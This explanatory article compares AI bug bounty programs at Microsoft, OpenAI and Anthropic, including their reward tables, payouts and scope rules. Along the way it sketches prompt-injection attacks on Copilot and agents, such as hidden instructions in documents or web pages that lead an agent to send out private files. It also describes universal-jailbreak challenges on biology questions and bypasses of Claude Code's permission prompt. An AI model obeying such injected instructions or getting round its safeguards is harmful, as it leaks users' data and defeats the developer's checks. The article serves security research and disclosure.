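Researchers have found both critical and important prompt injections in Copilot. Aim Security, a company that studies AI products, disclosed EchoLeak in 2025. In this attack, the attacker placed instructions in a document that Copilot processed automatically, so the victim didn't have to do anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the security industry's standard severity scale, according to The Next Web. It would be critical under Microsoft's current classification, and an excellent report of such an attack would earn $8,000 under the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty table of early 2026.

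A later attack, SearchLeak, stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot after a single click. As a prompt injection that needs a click, it would qualify for a severity rating of "important" and a bounty of at most $4,000. Taler, the researcher who disclosed it, had earlier used the same one-click technique against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. Microsoft received the Reprompt report in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in January 2026.

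The reward for attacks like these can depend more on the table's row than on its column. SearchLeak appears to have combined prompt injection with older web flaws, including server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server send requests. Microsoft offered up to $10,000 for a request forgery flaw rated important in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It pays the highest single reward for which a report qualifies, so a researcher who proved that the request forgery was serious in its own right might have earned $10,000 rather than $4,000. These amounts are inferred from the table and are not known payments.

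Researchers therefore have a financial reason to look for the conventional flaw behind an AI attack. This may also suit Microsoft's engineers, because they can fix a request forgery completely.

### How the AI rewards rose and fell

Microsoft's AI bounty started on October 12, 2023, as a program specifically for AI flaws. It covered the AI features of the Bing search engine and paid $2,000 to $15,000. According to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*, excellent reports of critical flaws in any of the three AI categories earned the maximum. Eligible findings included ways around Bing chat's limits on behavior and session length. This fits poorly with the classification Microsoft had published two months earlier, which excluded manipulation that affected only the attacker.

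In April 2024 Microsoft moved the bounty to the new Copilot brand. On November 19, 2024, it doubled both ends of the range, to $4,000 and $30,000. The table from that month contained only the three AI types, and Microsoft paid the same for each of them:

| Report quality | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| High | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Medium | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Low | $12,000 | $4,000 |

A researcher who reported a critical inference manipulation flaw could earn $30,000 at the end of 2024. By April 2026, the award for the same report had fallen 73 percent, to $8,000.

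Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced this cut. It added new types of flaw to the table in January 2025, presumably the conventional ones. In February it started using the online-services classification alongside the AI one, extended the bounty to WhatsApp and Telegram, and offered up to $5,000 for moderate flaws. The cut most likely came on May 16, 2025, for which the revision history lists an updated reward table but gives no details. The maximum was still $30,000 afterwards, but only deserialization and code injection could earn it.

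Microsoft doubled its Copilot rewards for the first Zero Day Quest, and *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) announced that April that the doubling would continue after the event. A critical AI flaw could then have earned $60,000 if the November 2024 table still applied. Neither of the 2026 Copilot tables mentions a multiplier, so Microsoft must have dropped it. The company may have ended the doubling when it revised the table, but it has not confirmed this.

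Microsoft has not reduced its AI rewards everywhere. In its 2024–25 program year, it added an AI category to the bounty for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, its software for managing customer records and building business applications. It revised that bounty again in September 2026. *Microsoft、Dynamics 365・Power Platformのバグ報奨金を最大6万ドルへ クロステナント脆弱性を重点評価* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the revision, put the maximum for inference manipulation at $30,000, nearly four times as much as in Copilot. Critical flaws that cross from one customer organization to another earn double, which brings the program's overall maximum to $60,000.

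The $8,000 maximum for inference manipulation in Microsoft 365 Copilot did not apply to AI flaws in every Microsoft product. The price was higher for Dynamics 365, perhaps because separate product groups have some say over their own rewards, or because Microsoft wants to attract researchers to business software that few of them study. The sales and customer records that companies store in Dynamics 365 are a less likely reason, since Microsoft 365 Copilot also handles sensitive business data.

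### What Microsoft has paid

Microsoft paid more than $20 million in bounties across all its products between July 2025 and June 2026, a record for the company. The money went to 562 researchers for 2,531 reports, and the largest reward was $200,000, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026). In the previous program year, Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers (Microsoft, 2025).

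The number of researchers grew much faster than the total paid, so the average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. In the latest year, the average report across all Microsoft products earned roughly $7,900, about as much as an excellent report of a critical AI flaw in Copilot earned at April 2026 rates.

Microsoft does not appear to have published how much of the $20 million was for Copilot. Google, by comparison, disclosed about $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025. The closest Microsoft figures are for Zero Day Quest, a competition in which Copilot was one of the main targets. At the first event, in 2025, Microsoft offered up to $4 million and paid $1.6 million after receiving more than 600 submissions. For 2026 it raised the offer to $5 million, SecurityWeek reported, and the competition accounted for $2.3 million of the latest year's total. Both events also covered cloud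 services, so the payouts are upper limits on what Microsoft paid for Copilot flaws through the competition.

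## OpenAI's security bounty and its rising maximum

OpenAI has raised the maximum payout of its security bounty twice. It offered up to $20,000 when the program opened in April 2023, up to $100,000 from March 2025 and up to about $172,000 from November 2026. The 2025 increase was for exceptional findings, and the typical payment stayed small. In 2026 OpenAI left the highest base reward at $100,000 but raised the rewards for more common flaws several times over. The 2026 changes therefore probably matter more to most researchers, even though the maximum rose by less than in 2025.

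### Conventional flaws in an AI company's systems

Most of the flaws OpenAI pays for through this program could occur at any internet company. In 2023 the scope included authentication (checking who a user is), authorization (deciding what that user may do), payments and APIs, according to Pringle. A failure of authentication or authorization in ChatGPT might let an attacker log in as someone else or open someone else's conversations. A payment flaw might give away paid subscriptions. A flaw in the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models, might expose the secret keys that identify paying customers.

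OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its security bounty in 2023 partly because investigating them takes a lot of specialist research, TechRadar reported. It now has separate bounties for unsafe behavior and biological risks.

In March 2025 OpenAI also offered temporary bonuses for conventional access control vulnerabilities, such as the online shop's missing access check. The bonuses ran until April 30 and covered flaws rated P1 to P3, the top three of the five priority levels on Bugcrowd's scale, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. OpenAI supported work on prompt injection separately, as one of the subjects of its research grants. The grants had gone to 28 projects out of more than 1,000 applications, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

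OpenAI's security program does pay for some AI vulnerabilities. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a report published on Bugcrowd, describes a prompt injection that made ChatGPT reveal other users' personal and health information. OpenAI paid $2,000 for it, and Bugcrowd lists the flaw as fixed, with a priority of P1, the highest rating. In the published summary, the researcher blames a "triage failure" and says the submissions were reopened before OpenAI validated them.

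Uzonyi also notes that a breach can be hard to distinguish from a hallucination, a problem conventional flaws don't have. A language model can invent a convincing medical record for a person who doesn't exist. If ChatGPT displays what looks like a stranger's record, an analyst has to check it against real data to decide whether anything leaked. When a missing access check exposes a record, there is much less doubt because the record comes straight from the company's database.

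### A higher maximum and a lower average

Within 24 hours of the program's launch in 2023, researchers had found 14 flaws. Pringle reported that the average payment was $1,287.50 and the largest was $6,500. If the average covers all 14, OpenAI paid about $18,000, and the 13 smaller rewards averaged $887. Since most rewards were $200 to $300, a few of those 13 must have been well over $1,000.

Even then, the $20,000 maximum didn't apply to everything in scope. OpenAI had separate reward tiers for each group of targets, and for some minor systems even the most severe flaw would earn less than $20,000.

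The March 2025 increase was for what OpenAI called "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". "Differentiated" presumably means that a finding has to stand out from other critical ones. OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by then, according to Abdullahi in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 417 about a year later, according to Quinn. The program rewarded almost as many reports in that year as in the two years before it.

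The average payment in spring 2026 was $590.95, less than half the average in the program's first days, although the maximum was five times as high. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because a single large reward greatly raised the first one and the later one covers only three months. But the higher maximum hadn't increased the payment for a typical report.

If the spring average held for the whole year, the 208 additional rewards cost OpenAI only about $123,000 in total, not much more than one payment at the new maximum.

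The figures below compare known payments with the highest base reward on offer at the time.

| Payment | Date | Amount | Share of the highest base reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first rewards | April 2023 | $1,287.50 | 6.4% |
| Largest of the first rewards | April 2023 | $6,500 | 32.5% |
| Average over three months | Spring 2026 | $590.95 | 0.6% |
| Uzonyi's P1 report | By August 2026 | $2,000 | 2% |
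| Hacktron's report | September 2026 | $6,500 | 6.5% |

Another payment suggests how strictly OpenAI judged which flaws were exceptional. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that the company Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let outsiders read private chats. It also gives a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of one that could earn $100,000. The flaw Parameter Labs found may have exposed only a few chats or been difficult to exploit. Still, a researcher who had read only the description of the top category could reasonably have expected more than $5,000.

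### The reward ranges of November 2026

OpenAI announced its new reward ranges in early November 2026 in a post called *Rewarding defenders with bigger bug bounties*. The base reward depends on the product and on the severity of the flaw, which OpenAI rates as medium, high, critical or exceptional. The base reward goes up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and $100,000 for an exceptional one. The core products include ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models.

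The midpoints of the ranges rose fourfold, but individual rewards may have risen by a different factor. For example, if a vendor raises only the top of a $1,000 to $3,000 range, to $15,000, the midpoint quadruples from $2,000 to $8,000, but a finding at the bottom still earns $1,000. How much more a researcher earns depends on where in the range OpenAI places the report.

The reward for low-severity flaws may not have risen. In 2023 it was $200, the smallest in the program. Pogorelec mentions larger ranges only for medium, high and critical findings, and Punto Informatico lists no low rating. Many small rewards would help to explain the spring average of $590.95. If OpenAI still pays the old rate for low-severity flaws, the average will rise by less than the midpoints did.

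OpenAI runs the bounty alongside an internal effort called Defense Factory, in which its engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If those models find most of the simple flaws first, the flaws left for outsiders to report should be harder to find, which would be one reason to pay more for each.

### How $100,000 becomes $172,000

OpenAI can apply three multipliers to the base reward. One is for the quality of the report, one for the researcher's loyalty to the program and one for priority targets, such as recently launched features. Punto Informatico gives an example in which an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT earns the full $100,000 base reward:

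- The flaw is in a recent feature, so OpenAI multiplies the reward by 1.30.
- The report is of high quality, which adds a multiplier of 1.15.
- The researcher is in the highest of the five loyalty tiers, called 31337, a hackers' spelling of "elite".

The final reward is $171,925, which OpenAI rounds to $172,000. The article doesn't give the loyalty multiplier, but it must be 1.15 to produce that total. The example also shows that OpenAI multiplies the factors, since adding the bonuses of 30, 15 and 15 percent would have produced $160,000.

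The table shows each step of the calculation. Its last column assumes the same multipliers apply to an ordinary critical flaw in a core product.

| Step | Multiplier | Exceptional critical flaw | Other critical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest base reward | None | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Recent feature | 1.30 | $130,000 | $39,000 |
| High-quality report | 1.15 | $149,500 | $44,850 |
| Highest loyalty tier | 1.15 | $171,925 | $51,577.50 |

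With every multiplier, a researcher earns about $52,000 for a critical flaw, roughly half of what an exceptional one can pay without any. A researcher whose report is on the borderline between the two ratings therefore has much more to gain from persuading OpenAI that the flaw is exceptional than from collecting bonuses.

The advertised maximum of $172,000 requires an experienced participant to find an exceptional flaw in a new feature and document it well. The highest tiers go to researchers who have taken part for longer, so a first-time reporter with the same flaw and an equally good report would get at most $149,500, assuming the lowest tier adds nothing. If the flaw were in an older part of ChatGPT, that limit would be $115,000.

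Report quality affects rewards less at OpenAI than at Google or Microsoft. At Google's launch rates, an excellent report earned 50 percent more than a poor one, and in Microsoft's old Copilot tables it could earn three or more times as much. OpenAI's multiplier adds 15 percent, though the company could still pay less for a weak report by choosing a lower base reward within the range.

OpenAI's largest multiplier is for recent features. OpenAI probably wants researchers to look at new code before attackers do, since fewer people have tested it. The bonus pools for its short campaigns may fund the 1.30 multiplier, or they may be additional money.

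### Payment for earlier reports

OpenAI also promised to apply the new ranges to flaws reported before the announcement if it hadn't yet decided on a reward, and to make up the difference if it had paid within the previous 30 days. Pogorelec reported that the calculation of this difference includes base and loyalty awards, so it may leave out the bonuses for quality and recent features.

For example, suppose OpenAI had paid $4,000 for a flaw on October 20 and the new ranges set the flaw's base reward at $18,000. The researcher would receive another $14,000, plus any loyalty bonus. A researcher who received $4,000 for an identical flaw on September 20 would get nothing more.

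The rule for undecided reports could help people who had waited a long time. A researcher who reported a flaw in July and was still waiting in November would be paid at the new rate, but one who reported in September and received a decision that month would not. A window based on the payment date is at least easy to check.

### What OpenAI paid Hacktron for

Articles such as *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) made Hacktron's reward widely known in September 2026. Both flaws were conventional, although the headline could suggest an attack on an AI model. The researchers used Claude to find and exploit the flaws.

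One flaw was in OpenAI's community forum, which a company called Discourse hosts on its own software. The software processed uploaded pictures with an open-source library, and a memory-handling error in that library let the researchers take control of the forum's server. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but the server's copy lacked the fix.

The other flaw was in OpenAI's sign-in system. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a configuration mistake let an attacker who controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who did. rootxharsh and colleagues used this to enter the accounts of several OpenAI employees. One employee's Codex had access to the company's internal code. The researchers had it propose a harmless change to that code, which proved their access without their having to read anything confidential.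 The whole process took less than 72 hours.

AI products have made a sign-in mistake much more dangerous, though no harder to fix. A few years ago, someone who broke into a ChatGPT account would mainly have found old conversations. Users can now connect ChatGPT and Codex to services such as GitHub, Slack and email, so an attacker who takes over an account may gain access to all of them.

OpenAI paid the $6,500 for the sign-in flaw alone because its rules excluded the forum. The researchers reported the forum flaw to Discourse through its HackerOne program, and Discourse had a fix ready two days later.

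Companies often make this exclusion because they can't give permission to attack systems that belong to someone else. But an attacker needed control of a site like the forum to exploit the sign-in flaw. A researcher who followed the rules could have reported the configuration mistake, but would have had trouble proving that it led to employees' accounts and internal code, which is the kind of proof OpenAI rewards.

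The team spent just under $3,000 on AI tokens, the units by which developers charge for their models, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026). That left only a little over $3,500 of the reward for the work of three people. Hacktron sells security services, however, so the publicity may have been worth more to it than the bounty.

### What the same finding would earn now

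The new ranges would probably give Hacktron several times as much, but the amount depends on how OpenAI rates the sign-in flaw:

- If it is critical and counts as a flaw in a core product, the base reward is up to $30,000, or $34,500 with the multiplier for a high-quality report.
- If it is exceptional, the base reward is up to $100,000, or $115,000 for a high-quality report.
- If it is only high, the reward is presumably lower than for a critical flaw.

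The critical rating seems most likely. OpenAI's largest reward in April 2023 was also $6,500, which suggests this was the usual limit for a critical flaw under the old ranges. The new limit of $30,000 is 4.6 times as much, which fits an average increase of more than fourfold. A reward close to $30,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate, although two payments of the same size are weak evidence for how the old ranges worked.

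The sign-in flaw arguably merits the exceptional rating, because the researchers reached OpenAI's internal code. But the old rules already offered $100,000 for exceptional findings, and OpenAI paid $6,500. Nothing in the November changes suggests it would judge the flaw differently now. The forum would also still be a problem if the exclusion still applies.

Hacktron doesn't qualify for back payment because OpenAI paid it on September 1, about a month before the 30-day window began. If OpenAI had paid in early October and had put the flaw at the top of the critical range, it would have owed Hacktron another $23,500.

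OpenAI raised its rewards two months after paying Hacktron, but no public evidence shows that criticism of a $6,500 reward prompted the increase. Pogorelec says the purpose was to encourage independent researchers to find vulnerabilities. Punto Informatico says the old rewards were rather low compared with competitors', but it uses Parameter Labs as its example and doesn't mention Hacktron.

On November 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The weakness that Hacktron exploited in July was in such a connection, between OpenAI's sign-in system and a forum run by another company. On November 2, OpenAI had announced a separate security sprint with another outside firm, Cathedral. Such arrangements can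 give researchers permission to test systems that a public bounty excludes.

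## Rewards for jailbreaks and unsafe behavior at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for reports of some failures in how their models behave that ordinary security bounties exclude. OpenAI has a public Safety Bug Bounty with a reported maximum of $7,500 and a private biology bounty that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic has offered money for universal jailbreaks since August 2024, mostly to researchers it has vetted.

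### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI lists three categories of problem in the program it opened in March 2026:

- Risks from agents. These include indirect prompt injections against a victim's agent, such as the one in OpenAI's browser. The category also includes an agent that performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other agent behavior that could plausibly cause material harm.
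- Proprietary information. A model's output reveals confidential information related to its reasoning, or a flaw exposes some other company secret.
- Account and platform integrity. Someone gets around the controls against automated use, manipulates the signals that tell OpenAI whether to trust an account, or evades a ban.

The agent category includes connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email and file storage. Researchers who test connectors must comply with the terms of service of the company whose service is connected. A flaw can therefore be in scope even when the most obvious way to demonstrate it is out of scope, much as OpenAI's rules excluded the forum that Hacktron used.

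The program requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, but one that works less often might still qualify. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, quotes the program's detailed rules as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact, if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

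The essay calls the 50 percent threshold far too high. This criticism is fair for prompt injection, because an attacker can easily repeat the attack. If a million agents read a hostile email that hijacks one in ten, the attacker would control 100,000 of them. The threshold does make triage easier, since an analyst can confirm or reject a report after a few attempts.

To earn the $7,500 maximum, a report must describe a high-severity problem that is consistently reproducible and include clear recommendations for fixing or mitigating it, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI can still pay less for such a report. It doesn't seem to have changed the maximum since the launch. The larger reward ranges of November 2026 were for the security bounty.

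The payments reported so far are small. In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn found that the program had rewarded two reports in its first few days, averaging $500. By about the middle of 2026 it had rewarded six, according to the forum essay, and the average over the previous three months was $250. Since $250 is the program's minimum, every reward in those months must have been $250. If the two early rewards came before those three months, the program had paid about $2,000 in total, roughly a quarter of one maximum reward.

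According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. The essay also suggests that too few people know about the program, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### When a report moves between programs

OpenAI may transfer a report between its safety and security programs, depending on the report's scope and which team is responsible for the problem. According to the safety program's announcement, a way for a banned user to return belongs in that program, while a way for a user to reach features or data beyond their permissions belongs in the security program.

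Other cases are less clear. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions that make a victim's agent send private files to an attacker. As an indirect prompt injection, this would earn up to $7,500 in the safety program. If the attack works only because a connector fails to check who may read the files, the security team might take the report. That team pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000.

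A transfer in the other direction could cost the researcher most of the reward. It would make little difference to the reward for a minor finding, because the two programs' average payments were close in spring 2026.

Google's single panel avoids this problem, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its announcement to pay the higher amount. As with Copilot, researchers can improve their chances by proving that a conventional flaw lies behind the attack. An attack that uses prompt injection can qualify for the higher-paying security bounty, through which OpenAI paid Uzonyi $2,000 for one.

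### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays for them in private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. The best documented campaigns concern biology. A model that explains how to make a dangerous pathogen could help someone without the necessary training, so OpenAI adds safeguards to block such answers and pays selected outsiders to try to defeat them.

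The first campaign opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. *OpenAI's Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions about biological and chemical risks. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answered with a single prompt in a new conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts.

*OpenAI's GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that September but disqualified any jailbreak that triggered OpenAI's moderation, even if it got every answer. This makes the test more realistic, because OpenAI could investigate or suspend a user whose conversation triggered moderation.

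For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited testing to the model in the desktop version of Codex. OpenAI has not published enough about the questions or the safeguards in each campaign to tell whether having fewer questions made the challenge easier.

In July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing program and doubled the prize to $50,000. According to OpenAI (2026), the increase applied to GPT-5.5 until testing ended on July 27, and to its successor, GPT-5.6. The company also plans to include later frontier models. It tells participants when the scope changes but doesn't promise to tell the public.

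| Model | Applications opened | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak | Prize for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 from July | None |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 | None |

In all four campaigns, OpenAI reserved the right to make smaller awards for partial success. In the earlier announcements, it promised the main prize only to the first winner. The July 2026 announcement omits the word "first", so OpenAI may now pay for more than one universal jailbreak, although it hasn't explicitly said so.

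Applicants need OpenAI's approval. In 2025, OpenAI wanted people with experience in security, chemical or biological risk, or red teaming (testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission). Applicants had to describe their record and submit a 150-word plan. The 2026 form asks only for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience.

Everyone accepted has to sign a nondisclosure agreement. For GPT-5, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Secrecy makes sense for a working jailbreak on biological weapons, but OpenAI also doesn't seem to have published whether anyone won. The doubled prize doesn't show whether anyone did. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded, or because someone had and the company wanted more people to try.

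### Anthropic's $15,000 bounty of 2024

Anthropic has published much more about its early results. It announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024 and ran it with HackerOne. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) said that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. But Anthropic had already been paying invited researchers who found safety issues in its released models.

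The new bounty differed because participants would attack safeguards that Anthropic hadn't yet released. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field, such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People with experience of jailbreaking language models had about a week to apply.

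They tested an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI systems that check what a user types and what the model writes, and block anything that appears to violate a list of principles. The principles allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

*Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded. The best attempt produced usable answers to five of the questions, according to *Kowatek's Anthropic dares you to jailbreak its new AI model*.

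The early version survived the bounty, but it also refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run. A system that refused every question would have survived too, so the result was less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic therefore built a version that blocked far fewer ordinary requests and offered it to the public for a more open test.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anyone could take part in the second test, which ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

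The safeguards held for five days, and then four entrants passed all eight levels in the last two days. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won the $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000 for being the first to pass every level. Anthropic had promised nothing to the other two, Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana, but decided to pay them too, which brought the total to $55,000. They must therefore have received $25,000 between them, an average of $12,500 each, which is more than the prize for being first.

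Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 conversations and about 3,700 hours of testing. It paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour, though almost all the participants earned nothing. At the spring 2026 average for its security bounty, OpenAI would have paid the same amount for about 93 reports.

The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and update its defenses. The result shows that a universal jailbreak existed, but finding and using one in practice would have been harder.

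Even with fixed questions, Anthropic had trouble deciding who had succeeded. It used a copy of Claude to compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and grading them all again would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent. Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

Staff then had to judge whether each successful method was universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* defines a universal jailbreak as a single input that consistently gets past a model's defenses. Anthropic seems to have allowed small changes between questions, because it called Senft-Grupp's method borderline partly for needing "nontrivial modifications". Researchers can't know before submitting exactly how much change is allowed.

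### Later bounties for biological safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic raised its maximum reward to $25,000. It invited participants from its 2024 bounty, along with new applicants, to test updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Anthropic wanted to find weaknesses before applying stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to its more capable models.

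The bounty closed on May 18. Four days later, Anthropic moved its participants to a new invitation-only program for Claude Opus 4. It doesn't appear to have published how many universal jailbreaks either program found or how much it paid. In a description of its safeguards, Anthropic lists a bounty with "substantial rewards" alongside measures such as paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

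The maximum has since risen to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The essay describes a private program, again with a nondisclosure agreement, for jailbreaks that make a model answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic itself announced maximums of $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025, so the $35,000 figure is less certain.

Anyone can also report a universal jailbreak on biological threats through the form in *Anthropic's Public Vulnerability Reporting*. In the form's introduction, Anthropic thanks the reporter but doesn't mention money. An uninvited researcher therefore has no promise of payment for a jailbreak that might earn an invited researcher tens of thousands of dollars.

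### Jailbreaks that help with hacking

Anthropic opened another channel for reporting jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after a dispute with the US government over Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return and a new HackerOne program where researchers can submit jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities.

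Neither this announcement nor a later one with more details gives a reward. The later post does contain something that could become the basis of a reward table: a draft scale for the severity of such jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. Anthropic adds up scores for four properties:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
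- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. The rating can also change with time. A jailbreak that made a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when nobody else knew about the flaw, but would get a 0 today because every scanner detects it.

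Amazon's finding might also have received a 0, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, a reward table based on this scale would have paid little or nothing for a report that led to the withdrawal of a major product. However, Anthropic lets its staff raise a rating when the formula understates the risk, but not lower one.

### What Anthropic's security bounty covers

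Anthropic also has a public bounty on HackerOne for flaws in its infrastructure and code. As of May 2026, this program excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asked people to email those reports to a separate address and did not mention a reward.

The only amount given in the text of Anthropic's rules is $100, which the company may pay for a report that leads it to warn of a risk in its documentation, or for a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic coordinating. For other findings, the rules distinguish between core and non-core products, presumably with lower rewards for non-core ones.

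Anthropic counts new features as non-core for a month if it releases them as a beta or research preview. OpenAI instead multiplies rewards by 1.30 for recent features. Anthropic may expect many simple flaws in unfinished products and not want to pay full price for them. But its rule gives researchers a reason to wait a month before reporting what they find, though someone else may report it first.

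Anthropic has some rules specific to Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command, and researchers have found ways to bypass this step. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a broad fix and warned that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. It also pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. These rules make sense for a company planning a single fix, but researchers can't see that plan and may spend days on a bypass that earns them nothing.

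The table summarizes the routes for reporting a flaw to Anthropic.

| What the researcher has found | Where to report it | Published reward |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak on biology, by an invited researcher | Private bounty | Reportedly up to $35,000 |
| Universal jailbreak on biology, by anyone else | Public form | None stated |
| Jailbreak that unlocks Fable 5's hacking abilities | HackerOne program | None stated |
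| Any other jailbreak | Email | None stated |
| Flaw in infrastructure or code | Public security bounty | $100 for some minor findings; varies for others |

### What a partial result earns

Most bounties pay less for less serious flaws, as Microsoft did for Copilot prompt injections that required a click. A prize for a universal jailbreak has no smaller award for partial success, so a method that gets the model to answer nine out of ten questions doesn't qualify.

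The two designs can be compared using a hypothetical severity table for OpenAI's GPT-5 biology bounty, which did not use one. The table would pay $25,000 for a prompt that gets the model to answer all ten questions, $10,000 for at least five and $250 for fewer.

| Result | OpenAI's GPT-5 prizes | Invented severity table |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt answers all ten questions | $25,000 for the first | $25,000 |
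| Two prompts answer five different questions each | $10,000 for the first team | $20,000 |
| One prompt answers five questions | Nothing guaranteed | $10,000 |
| One prompt answers one question | Nothing guaranteed | $250 |

At the table's rates, a researcher whose prompt got the model to answer five questions, the best result in Anthropic's 2024 bounty, would earn $10,000. Under OpenAI's actual rules, any payment would be at the company's discretion.

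The difference also affects who takes part. Suppose a skilled researcher expects a 5 percent chance of answering all ten questions and a 40 percent chance of answering at least five but not all. Ignoring the risk that someone else wins first, the prize is worth an average of 0.05 × $25,000 = $1,250. The table's $10,000 award for a partial result adds 0.40 × $10,000 = $4,000, for a total of $5,250. An expected $1,250 for two weeks of work would discourage many professionals.

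But partial results are common, and a developer might have to pay for many of them. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people passed the first level and only four entrants passed the eighth. Paying $250 to each person who passed the first level would have cost Anthropic $84,750, more than it paid for the whole challenge, and most of the results would have taught it little.

The table also rewards people for splitting up their work. Two prompts that answer five questions each earn $20,000, almost as much as a universal jailbreak, so a researcher who finds a universal one might be tempted to submit weaker versions of it first, a temptation that a prize removes.

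OpenAI and Anthropic have been less strict than an all-or-nothing rule would require. OpenAI's 2025 bounties had a second prize, and Anthropic paid $25,000 to two people who weren't entitled to it. Discretionary awards let a company pay for a valuable partial result without paying for hundreds of trivial ones, but researchers can't count on the money when they decide whether to take part.

### The argument over paying for jailbreaks

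Paying for jailbreaks is easiest to justify for a small number of extremely harmful subjects. With a fixed set of questions, researchers know what they have to achieve and the developer can check whether they have succeeded. The forum essay points out that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak if the model was capable enough to help. Missing that jailbreak could lead to far more than $50,000 in damage.

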